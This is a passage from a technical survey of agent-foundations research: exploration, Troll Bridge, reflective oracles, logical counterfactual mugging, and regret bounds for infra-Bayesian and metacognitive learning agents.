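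The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to take a random action with some small probability $\epsilon$. Every action then has a positive probability, so conditional expectations are well defined, and the agent's beliefs about each action eventually come from having tried it. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the agent would sometimes take the ten and find that it pays 10.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration rounds as a special case and not apply what it learned in them to ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent could prevent such predictions by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

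The direct loss from exploring is small if the actions are harmless. An agent that chooses at random in 2% of rounds takes the $5 in 1% of them and gives up an average of five cents a round. The loss can be much larger if some action is a trap, since an agent that is forced to try every action will eventually try that one.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because a rare random action may have different consequences from the same action taken as a matter of policy. For example, suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. The agent would then learn that stealing leads to high reward. But if it adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not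 hire it.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* presents a harder problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who also found the untrollable prior. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the reason counts as dumb if Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes it is inconsistent, so the agent could cross safely.

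Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to its own actions and assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute. It follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action it is certain it won't take. Otherwise it chooses the action with the highest expected value and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do, so it blocks the misleading proofs of the five-and-ten problem. This agent crosses for a dumb reason if it crosses because of the chicken rule. Let $B$ be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

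1. Suppose that $B$ is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because the agent believes what is provable, it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must therefore have crossed under the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if $B$ is provable, $B$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $B$ is provable.

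The agent becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion and wades through the stream. The sizes of the payoffs make no difference, so the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. An agent that weighed the risk, giving its logic a 1% chance of being inconsistent, would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

One reader of the essay thought the agent's reasoning was sane and that it was right to stay away. An agent that demands proof before it acts, the reader argued, could cross only after proving that its own logic is sound, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can prove that. Demski agrees that the fault isn't obvious, but compares the case to chess. A player who considers an unusual move has to work out what it leads to. If the player instead reasons "I would have to be mad to play that, and a mad player would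 lose", the player may dismiss good moves merely because they are unusual.

Forced exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can count exploration as another dumb reason for crossing, and the same argument still applies. Demski reports a version for an agent that bases its decisions on logical induction and explores at random, though he omits the proof. This agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it notices the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

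A reinforcement learner that doesn't reason logically escapes this problem. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts out pessimistic about the bridge may never cross, but one that starts out optimistic always crosses. Demski therefore finds it plausible that learners like Kosoy's handle Troll Bridge well, since they would eventually discard any hypothesis that lost them reward by keeping them off the bridge. He still wants to know what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like from the agent's own perspective.

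In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski answers that what an agent expects if it were to take an action should equal what it expects given that it takes the action, because someone could exploit any difference with a series of bets. But the agent shouldn't calculate the first expectation from the second. Then, even if a proof of $B$ makes the conditional expectation bad in step 2 above, the agent could still rate crossing highly and cross for a good reason. The argument therefore fails, $B$ is never proved, and the two expectations never actually differ. Demski hadn't constructed an agent that works this way.

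### Learning only from actions taken

Bounded rational inductive agents avoid the problem by never assigning a value to an option they don't take. Consider a repeated five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. An agent that always takes the five can't justify an estimate above 0.5, so a hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1 exceeds the agent's estimate in every round. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and because every test yields 1, it can't keep rejecting it. A proof that the ten would have yielded nothing makes no difference, because the agent judges hypotheses only by test results.

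The same argument applies to a repeated Troll Bridge in which the troll blows up the bridge only if arithmetic is inconsistent. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, "cross and promise 1" always delivers the promised payoff if arithmetic is consistent. By the theorem on guaranteed values, the agent then crosses in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, without having to prove that arithmetic is consistent. A troll that blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed only as a test could still deter it from crossing.

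Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which no deterministic agent can do well when compared with the options it didn't take. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 0.5 more, so its regret, measured this way, is 0.5 in every round. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, which is the most any deterministic agent can get.

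An agent that can randomize independently of the world could keep its average regret low, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this. They give an example in which low regret means low reward. An agent takes option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 gives a reward of $\frac14 + \frac{p}{2}$, and option 2 gives $\frac{p}{4}$ more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

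Avoiding these comparisons has two drawbacks. The criterion applies only when the same kind of decision recurs many times, so it doesn't help with a bridge the agent will cross only once. The agent also has to test every hypothesis that keeps promising a higher payoff, including one that recommends an irreversible action.

### Agents that model agents like themselves

Even before choosing an action, a Bayesian who plays against other learners has the problem of finding a prior that includes them. Game theorists say the players' priors have a grain of truth when each prior gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow. A classic theorem states that if this condition holds in an infinitely repeated game and all players are Bayes-optimal, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

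Small classes of policies can meet the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which every policy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any belief about such opponents is also a policy of this kind. If the designer adds tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. This is typical, because finding the best response to every policy in a class usually takes more computing power than any of those policies has, and two bounded agents can't each have more computing power than the other.

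The paper's solution gives all the agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that tells them whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may contain random steps and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may give either answer or choose between them at random.

That freedom avoids a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers by a fair coin toss, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time, and any answer is allowed when the probability is one half.

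With the oracle, one class of policies contains every computable policy and also the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs over the class, so the grain of truth condition holds. Bayes-optimal agents may still learn badly in an unknown environment, because believing that exploration could lead to a trap can stop them from exploring. Agents that use posterior sampling do better and come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so an algorithm can approximate them.

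A serious objection is that all the agents must share one oracle. The paper defines everything relative to a single reflective oracle, but there are many, and they can differ on any question whose answer the definition leaves open. Suppose that Alice and Bob both win if they output the same bit. Alice's program asks the oracle whether Bob's is more likely to output 1 and copies the answer, and Bob's does the same with Alice's. One reflective oracle answers 1 to both questions, and another answers 0 to both. Each oracle's answers are correct if both programs consult it. But if Alice uses the first oracle and Bob the second, she outputs 1 and he outputs 0, though each was certain that the other would match. Sharing an oracle therefore amounts to agreeing in advance on how to settle every such tie, and a theory of how agents learn about one another ought to explain how they reach that agreement.

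Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues take the idea further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025). In their theory, an agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose an agent thinks that, whether it cooperates or defects, the other player will do the same with probability $q$. It expects $0.75q$ from cooperating and $0.25q + (1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above two thirds. Against an exact copy, $q$ is 1. Classical game theory recommends defecting even then, because the agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy.

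Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely the others resemble it. They also argue that agents have good reason to expect some resemblance. A universe with similar agents takes less code to describe, so it is more probable under a prior that favours short programs. Two AI systems built on the same base model would be an example of similar agents. However, the convergence result requires a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues obtain from reflective oracles for their most general agents, so the objection about a shared oracle applies to those agents as well.

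### Logical counterfactual mugging

Prediction creates another difficulty for an agent that learns from computation, which Demski and Garrabrant introduce with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that the card is high. Bob reasons well and is rewarded for accuracy, while Alice loses $p^2$ dollars.

If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25 cents, since Bob then always says one half. So before the draw she would like to commit to never showing her card, even though she would want to break that commitment after drawing a low one. Updateless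 decision theory recommends that an agent always do what it would have committed to before it learned anything.

Demski and Garrabrant note that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In the logical version, a program's output replaces the random draw. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reliable predictor runs a program $P$. If $P$ outputs 0, the predictor asks the agent to pay 0.10. If $P$ outputs 1, the predictor gives the agent 1, but only if the agent would have paid after an output of 0. An agent that gives each output a probability of one half values a policy of paying at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45. Once the agent has run $P$ and seen a 0, it would only lose 0.10 by paying, because the case in which it would have gained was mathematically impossible.

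If the agent refuses to pay, it gives up a policy it valued at 0.45. If it pays, it acts as though it hadn't learned the output, and an agent that did this with every output would get no benefit from its computer. With an ordinary coin, the agent can go back to a prior that includes both outcomes. An agent with limited computing power has no such prior for computations, because its earliest beliefs about programs are crude and leave out possibilities it thinks of only later. Somebody has to decide which computations the agent may learn from before it fixes its policy.

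A bounded rational inductive agent refuses to pay. Its criterion judges each round separately, and "refuse, and keep the 0.10" never breaks its promise.

Kosoy has proposed a way to reconcile the two demands when the situation repeats. Her proposal belongs to a design in which one part of the agent learns from simulations and another part acts in the world. The answer depends on whether the predictor keeps using the same program:

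| | Average per round if the agent pays when asked | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The same program every time, which outputs 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| A new program every time, half of which output 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the first case, Kosoy's agent learns the output and stops paying. In the second, what it has learned about earlier programs isn't enough to predict the next program's output, and the policy of paying earns real rewards in about half of the rounds. The agent therefore pays, as updateless decision theory recommends. Kosoy expects the agent to pay even if the predictor changes the program only every $k$ rounds.

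The proposal gives up some reward. Before the first run of a program that the predictor will reuse forever, a commitment to pay was also worth 0.45 a round, but an agent that intends to learn the output and then refuse to pay doesn't get it. Kosoy also leaves open what makes a program "new", and a program that resembles earlier ones may not really be new. She has not stated or proved the exact condition under which a learning agent comes to act like an updateless one.

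An agent that expects such offers has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would keep their own way of making decisions and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

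## Setting a regret benchmark and proving a bound

The theorems about logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents describe the long run and allow any amount of bad behaviour before then. A regret bound is stronger because it limits how much reward an agent can have lost by a given time. To state one for an agent with a computer, the theorist must first decide what information about programs the benchmark policy can use.

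### Three possible benchmarks

A metacognitive agent's law $\Lambda$ assigns each policy a joint credal set over program outputs and the agent's history. Kosoy derives two simpler laws from it, which describe only the external interface. She obtains $\Lambda_?$ by ignoring the programs and the internal interface, so its benchmark is the best policy that cannot query the computer. She obtains $\Lambda_!$ the same way, but first conditions on the true table of outputs $\Upsilon^*$, so the benchmark policy knows every output without querying the computer. To condition the credal set, she keeps the distributions that gave the true table the highest probability and updates those by Bayes' rule. With $\Lambda$ itself, the benchmark is the best policy that may query the computer and is penalized for doing so.

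Suppose half of the programs in the betting example output 1, with no usable pattern.

| Benchmark | What the benchmark policy earns per round | Regret if the agent always takes the safe option | Regret if it runs every program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Lambda_?$: no queries | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| $\Lambda$: queries at a cost | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| $\Lambda_!$: every output for free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

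An agent that never uses its computer has no regret against $\Lambda_?$, so meeting that benchmark doesn't show that an agent learned anything from computation. Against $\Lambda_!$, even the best possible agent loses 0.05 a round forever. One could subtract the fee in this example, but in general nobody knows how much of the gap an agent could have avoided. Kosoy notes that insisting on $\Lambda_!$ leads to agents like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which no computer can run.

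Regret against $\Lambda$ goes to zero when the agent makes the best use of its computer that its true hypotheses allow. The benchmark rises when one of those hypotheses is more informative. If half of the programs belong to a predictable family and a hypothesis describes that family correctly, the best policy pays the fee only on the other half and earns 0.725. The agent needs low regret on every true hypothesis, so it must also reach 0.725.

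The benchmark also falls if the agent's only true hypothesis leaves every output open, because Murphy can then make all the programs output 0. The best guarantee is then the safe 0.50, so an agent that never runs a program has no regret. How informative a bound against $\Lambda$ is therefore depends on the hypothesis class.

Kosoy adds that one could in principle restate low regret against $\Lambda$ as low regret against an ordinary law, built from infradistributions. But she doubts anyone could guess that law without starting from metacognitive agents, because its form would be so peculiar.

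### Counting two kinds of samples

In the lamp example, the agent learned a simple physical hypothesis from about 110 days of watching, and learned that a slow program and a fast one agree from about 5,010 runs. Kosoy wants a regret bound that captures this. Take any physical hypothesis $H$ and any purely mathematical hypothesis $M$, both true. The agent should earn what the two together guarantee once it has enough physical samples for the complexity of $H$ and enough computational samples for the complexity of $M$. One way to write the requirement is that average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ whenever

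$$N_{\text{phys}} \ge n_{\text{phys}}(C(H), \varepsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad N_{\text{comp}} \ge n_{\text{comp}}(C(M), \varepsilon),$$

where $C$ is complexity in bits and the functions on the right depend on the class of hypotheses.

Counting the samples separately makes the requirement much stronger. If the bound counted only days, "$H$ and $M$" would be one hypothesis of 5,100 bits, and the agent would have about 5,110 days, or 14 years, to learn it. An agent could meet that bound without ever using its spare time.

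### Guessing a password

The number of samples an agent needs depends on what each one rules out. The estimate for the lamp assumed that every observation eliminates half of the remaining wrong hypotheses. Suppose instead that a door opens only for a secret 40-bit password. If each attempt eliminated half of the candidates, the agent would find the password in about 50 attempts. But a failed attempt eliminates only one candidate, so at one attempt per second the agent needs about 17,000 years on average.

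A computer helps if the agent can test passwords away from the door. Suppose the door displays a code, the output of a known program $f$ on the password, and no other password gives the same code. Real computer systems protect passwords with programs like $f$, which are fast to run and, as far as anyone knows, very slow to invert. If the agent can run $f$ a million times a second, it can check all the 40-bit passwords in under 13 days and then open the door at the first attempt. With an 80-bit password, the search would take about 38 billion years.

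The code determines the password, so a policy that knows every output of $f$ without computing it opens either door immediately. Against that benchmark, an excellent reasoner at the 80-bit door has the same regret as an agent that does nothing. A policy that must run $f$ itself is a fairer benchmark for an agent with the same computer. It opens the 40-bit door within two weeks and can't realistically open the 80-bit door.

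However, the designer can bring the difficulty back through the choice of hypotheses. Suppose the class contains "the password for this code is $x$" for every $x$. The true hypothesis has only 40 bits, and a policy that used it would open the door at once, but the agent may need $2^{40}$ runs to have low regret on it. Kosoy's requirement is useful only for classes in which the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than exponentially in the number of bits, for instance linearly.

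### Learning how to learn about programs

Running programs can also improve the agent's later learning. Suppose it expects to meet many slow programs like the one behind the lamp, each with a fast equivalent of 5,000 bits. Learning each equivalent from scratch takes about 125 hours of runs. Now suppose all the fast programs share a template, and 200 bits are enough to describe how each one fills it in. Once the agent has learned the template, learning the next fast program takes about 210 runs, or a little over five hours.

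Kosoy calls an agent recursively metalearning if it can always make this kind of gain, and she offers the definition as a formal account of recursive self-improvement. Every hypothesis $\Theta$ about programs comes with a prior $\zeta_\Theta$ over its refinements, which are the smaller credal sets that rule out more. The agent must satisfy a good enough regret bound, which for $\Theta$ may depend on $\zeta_\Theta$. If $\Theta$ is true, the agent should then be able to use $\zeta_\Theta$ as its prior for further learning. In the template case, $\Theta$ is the claim that the fast programs share a template, and $\zeta_\Theta$ gives high probability to programs that fit it.

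The definition also requires the hypothesis class to contain quoted beliefs, such as "the belief computed by program B is true". A quoted belief may be more complex than the program that represents it, but only by a slowly growing function such as a polynomial. The agent can then discover a better prior by computation, adopt it, and use it to look for an even better one.

The two conditions tend to conflict. Quotation makes the class very rich, and the password example shows how a rich class can make low regret unachievable. Kosoy defines what the agent should achieve but leaves open which algorithm could achieve it.

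### Regret bounds for worst-case hypotheses

Bounds against worst-case benchmarks already exist for agents without a computer. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves a simple case, in which each action has a fixed credal set over outcomes and Murphy may choose any distribution from it at each step. The agent usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and explores less and less often. Suppose the true law guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6 for some action. Whatever Murphy does, that action's observed average can't settle below 0.6, and the agent prefers another action only if its average is higher. Murphy can make a bad action look good for a while, but only by giving the agent good rewards when it takes that action.

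The essay also reports a more general theorem by Kosoy, which covers laws with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other no matter what Murphy does. Neither theorem gives a rate.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved rates for bandits that may have infinitely many arms. The benchmark is the arm with the best guaranteed reward, so over $N$ rounds the regret is

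$$N \cdot \max_x \min_{\zeta \in H(x)} E_\zeta[r] \;-\; \min_\nu \sum_{n=1}^{N} E_\nu[r_n],$$

where $H(x)$ is the credal set of outcomes for arm $x$, and $\nu$ ranges over everything Murphy may do within those sets, including reacting to the agent's past choices.

One of her examples is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the crossing road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected total of beach and cinema trips. The hypothesis does not specify how this total divides between the beach and the cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The agent's regret over $N$ days is $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$, meaning it grows like $\sqrt N$ apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret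 per day therefore roughly halves each time the number of days quadruples.

A variant of the betting example has the same structure. Suppose each round offers bets on two programs, and the expected number of 1s among their outputs is always 1.2, a constant the agent has to learn. Murphy decides which program is more likely to output 1. Betting on one program guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.2, because the other program may be certain to output 1. Splitting the bet equally guarantees 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe option.

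Kosoy assumes that each credal set restricts only the expected outcome, and does so through linear equations. The second assumption rules out many hypotheses of the form "this arm yields at least 0.6", and she found that simple bandits with such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds. If there are only a few arms, the agent can use methods for adversarial bandits, whose regret grows with the number of arms. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, but it grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space, and it gets worse when the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes at a shallow angle.

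Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, developed a general theory of which classes of this kind an agent can learn. Their algorithm estimates what each action will lead to, then chooses actions that either earn well or help it tell the hypotheses apart. Over $T$ rounds its regret satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

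$\beta$ limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, $\alpha$ limits how much they overstate the reward in total, and $\delta$ is the probability that these limits fail. The decision-estimation coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is roughly the regret per round that the agent risks on hypotheses its actions can barely distinguish from its current estimate, where $\varepsilon$ sets what counts as "barely". If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, say $c\varepsilon$, the main term is $2c\sqrt{\beta T}$, which grows at the familiar $\sqrt T$ rate.

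The password class fails this test. If the agent expects no reward and spreads its attempts over all the passwords, it tries some password with probability at most $2^{-40}$. The hypothesis that this password works is then almost indistinguishable from the hypothesis that none does, but if it is true, entering the password earns the full reward. The coefficient therefore stays near its maximum until $\beta/T$ falls below $2^{-40}$, which takes more than a trillion rounds. Appel and Kosoy show that, given a good enough estimator, regret can grow more slowly than $T$ raised to some power below 1 if the coefficient shrinks like a power of $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm achieves this.

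The estimates come from a prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis, as in Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting. With $2^{100}$ hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the total inaccuracy is at most about 75, so the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market's predictions are too high. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimistic bettor has a reason to bet against it.

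For linear bandits, the theory improves the regret bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear. For episodic reinforcement learning with $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$ over $T$ episodes. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

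In this framework, a round of the betting game is a two-step episode in which the agent first decides whether to run the program and then whether to bet. There are four states (the start, a 0 seen, a 1 seen, and no run) and two actions at each step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about $22.6\sqrt T$. An agent that always takes the safe option has regret $0.20\,T$, and the bound falls below this only after about 12,800 rounds, even though the lesson is as simple as running the program first.

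### Making the learner efficient

A statistical guarantee is useful only if the agent can compute its next action in time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a class of linear bandits in which a learner with $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ regret runs in polynomial time. Arms and outcomes are points in balls of any dimension, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. The solution set of those equations must not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes.

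They count a learner as efficient only if its regret grows no faster than $T^{1-a}$ for some fixed $a$ above 0. If average regret only had to go to zero, a learner could postpone an exponentially long computation until enough rounds had passed for the computation's running time to count as polynomial in $T$.

Their learner gives each arm a score based on a game with Murphy. Murphy may choose any outcome in the ball but has to pay the agent more for an outcome less like those it has seen. (The infradistribution in which Murphy pays for departing from the agent's best guess had the same form.) The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is surprising enough, then revises its record and chooses again. If the payment is scaled by $\lambda$, each revision costs about $\lambda$ in regret, and the learner needs only about $\log T$ revisions. The remaining error costs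 about $1/\lambda$ per round. The total is

$$\lambda \log T + \frac{T}{\lambda},$$

and setting $\lambda = \sqrt T$ gives the stated rate. (An earlier version waited for a fixed number of rounds between revisions and had a regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, which worked from their notes.)

Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This is a problem for an agent that learns about programs, because its uncertainty about the outputs of ten programs is most naturally a distribution over the 1,024 possible combinations. The problem is also hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations have a slightly richer form. In all these cases planning itself is hard, so even an agent that knew the true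 hypothesis could not quickly find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

### Good fortune that no hypothesis explains

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which predates these rates, calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak". Its objection concerns environments that none of the agent's laws describes well, so faster learning within the class does not answer it.

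The policy described earlier plays a bad action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. In an example with invented numbers, the bad action reduces reward by 0.2 a step, and each observation of 1 reduces it by another 0.8 whatever the agent does. Under a law that leaves the observations open, Murphy could alternate them, and the agent would lose 0.6 a step on average, 0.4 from the observations and 0.2 from the bad action. Murphy does more damage by showing a 1 every time, which loses the agent 0.8 a step but also breaks the pattern, so the agent stops playing the bad action. Under a law that forces some randomness on each observation, the alternation soon ends by chance. The policy therefore has low regret under every law of this simple kind, even though it would needlessly lose 0.2 a step forever in a world that really does alternate.

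A law can remove such a flaw without describing the environment completely. For example, a policy might play the bad action as long as it sees the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. One of the agent's laws might require a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. Two thirds of the positions are then open, so if Murphy fills them all with 1s, the agent loses $\tfrac23 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53$ a step. About 61% of positions are square-free, so on the square-free sequence the agent loses $0.61 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \approx 0.69$ a step. Under this law, Murphy therefore prefers to exploit the flaw, so a policy with low regret can't have it.

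The essay concludes that infra-Bayesian agents are prepared for unexplained bad luck but not for unexplained good luck. For example, an agent may have learned that a hot stove burns its hand, while expecting everything it doesn't understand to go as badly as possible. If enough pleasant surprises then contradict all its laws, the agent isn't guaranteed to avoid touching the stove.

One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything unexplained, but the average must be taken over some time frame. Any fixed time frame fails in a world where good and bad periods keep growing longer. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the laws depend on its discount factor $\gamma$, but the definition of learnability keeps the laws fixed as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

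Choosing the Bayes-optimal policy, rather than any policy with low regret, removes only some failures. In the essay's example, the observations repeat a message in Morse code that promises a long reward if the agent keeps playing the bad action until a certain step. The reward never comes, and the agent receives a new message with an apology and another promise. Under a contrived prior, in which hardly any hypothesis except "the promise is true" explains the message, the agent complies repeatedly for a substantial part of its life. The same can happen to an infra-Bayesian agent. The essay suggests that a prior favouring simple hypotheses would probably prevent this. As partial support, it cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a predictor with the Solomonoff prior learns that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable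 rule.

Kosoy's theory partly answers this objection in two ways. First, Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis gets at least about as much reward as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees, so one sufficiently informative law is enough. Second, an agent with a computer can get such a law by naming a program, such as the short one that identifies square-free numbers. But the objection still applies if the agent's hypotheses about programs are too weak to predict that program's output with little computation.

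### An agent with worst-case hypotheses in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent represents its uncertainty with a finite set of evaluators and chooses the policy whose lowest evaluation is highest.

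They first checked that the agent reduces to an ordinary Bayesian one when it has no worst-case uncertainty. On four two-armed bandits, with the same random seeds, the two agents' curves were identical.

In the next task, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison had a prior concentrated on one corner of the allowed region, and some chose arm 1. These agents are a weak baseline, as Aryal and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. Neither kind of agent learns anything in this task.

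Another test used Newcomb's problem. The agent can see 1 dollar in one box, and a second box contains 10 dollars only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the first box. Taking only the second box is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent chose optimally at every accuracy, but it already knew the accuracy and all the payoffs, so this too tested how it chooses rather than how it learns.

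The last experiment did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of giving a reward of -1,000. The agent could carry on afterwards, so this was not a trap. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky and used an ordinary prior for everything else.

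| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best. Versions that used Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, did no better overall. With the badly mistaken prior, their median regret was 595.2.

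In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing that prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull, so the agent gave up 0.4 reward in nearly every round to avoid a nonexistent danger.

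This caution suits short runs. In a risky world, an agent that pulled the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe and then switched would make 100 such pulls on average, for an expected regret of about 960. An agent that never pulls that arm loses 0.4 a round in a safe world, reaching 960 after 2,400 rounds. On longer runs, the agent that tests the arm would have the lower worst-case regret. Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret still grows linearly. A learner with low regret on each of the hypotheses "the world is safe" and "the world is risky" would have to find out which one is true.

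The agent has no internal interface. It acts by pulling arms and choosing boxes, and it observes the results. It evaluates each candidate policy at every step, but the designers fixed that computation in advance. The agent has no beliefs about what the computation will return and gives up no reward to run it.

### What a bound for program queries would need

None of the theorems above covers an agent that learns by querying programs. One obstacle is that their hypotheses describe each round or episode separately, with Murphy choosing a new distribution every time, whereas a program's output never changes. Suppose each program in the betting example comes up in ten different rounds. An agent that remembers outputs pays the fee once per program and averages 0.745 a round, but a hypothesis that constrains each round separately can guarantee only 0.70. Such a hypothesis also can't express that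 two programs in different rounds always have opposite outputs. The agent needs a learnable class of hypotheses about the whole table of outputs in $\Gamma$.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related prediction problem in which a hypothesis can leave the output partly undetermined. For example, if a program can output 0, 1 or 2, the true hypothesis might allow 0 or 1 but rule out 2. The learner may predict several outputs at once, and its prediction is wrong if it omits the actual output or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes over $N$ predictions is constant, grows like $\sqrt N$, or grows like $N$, depending on the class of hypotheses. A similar classification for hypotheses about $\Gamma$ would show designers which classes are worth using, but it would also have to account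 for a learner that chooses its own programs and uses resources to run them.

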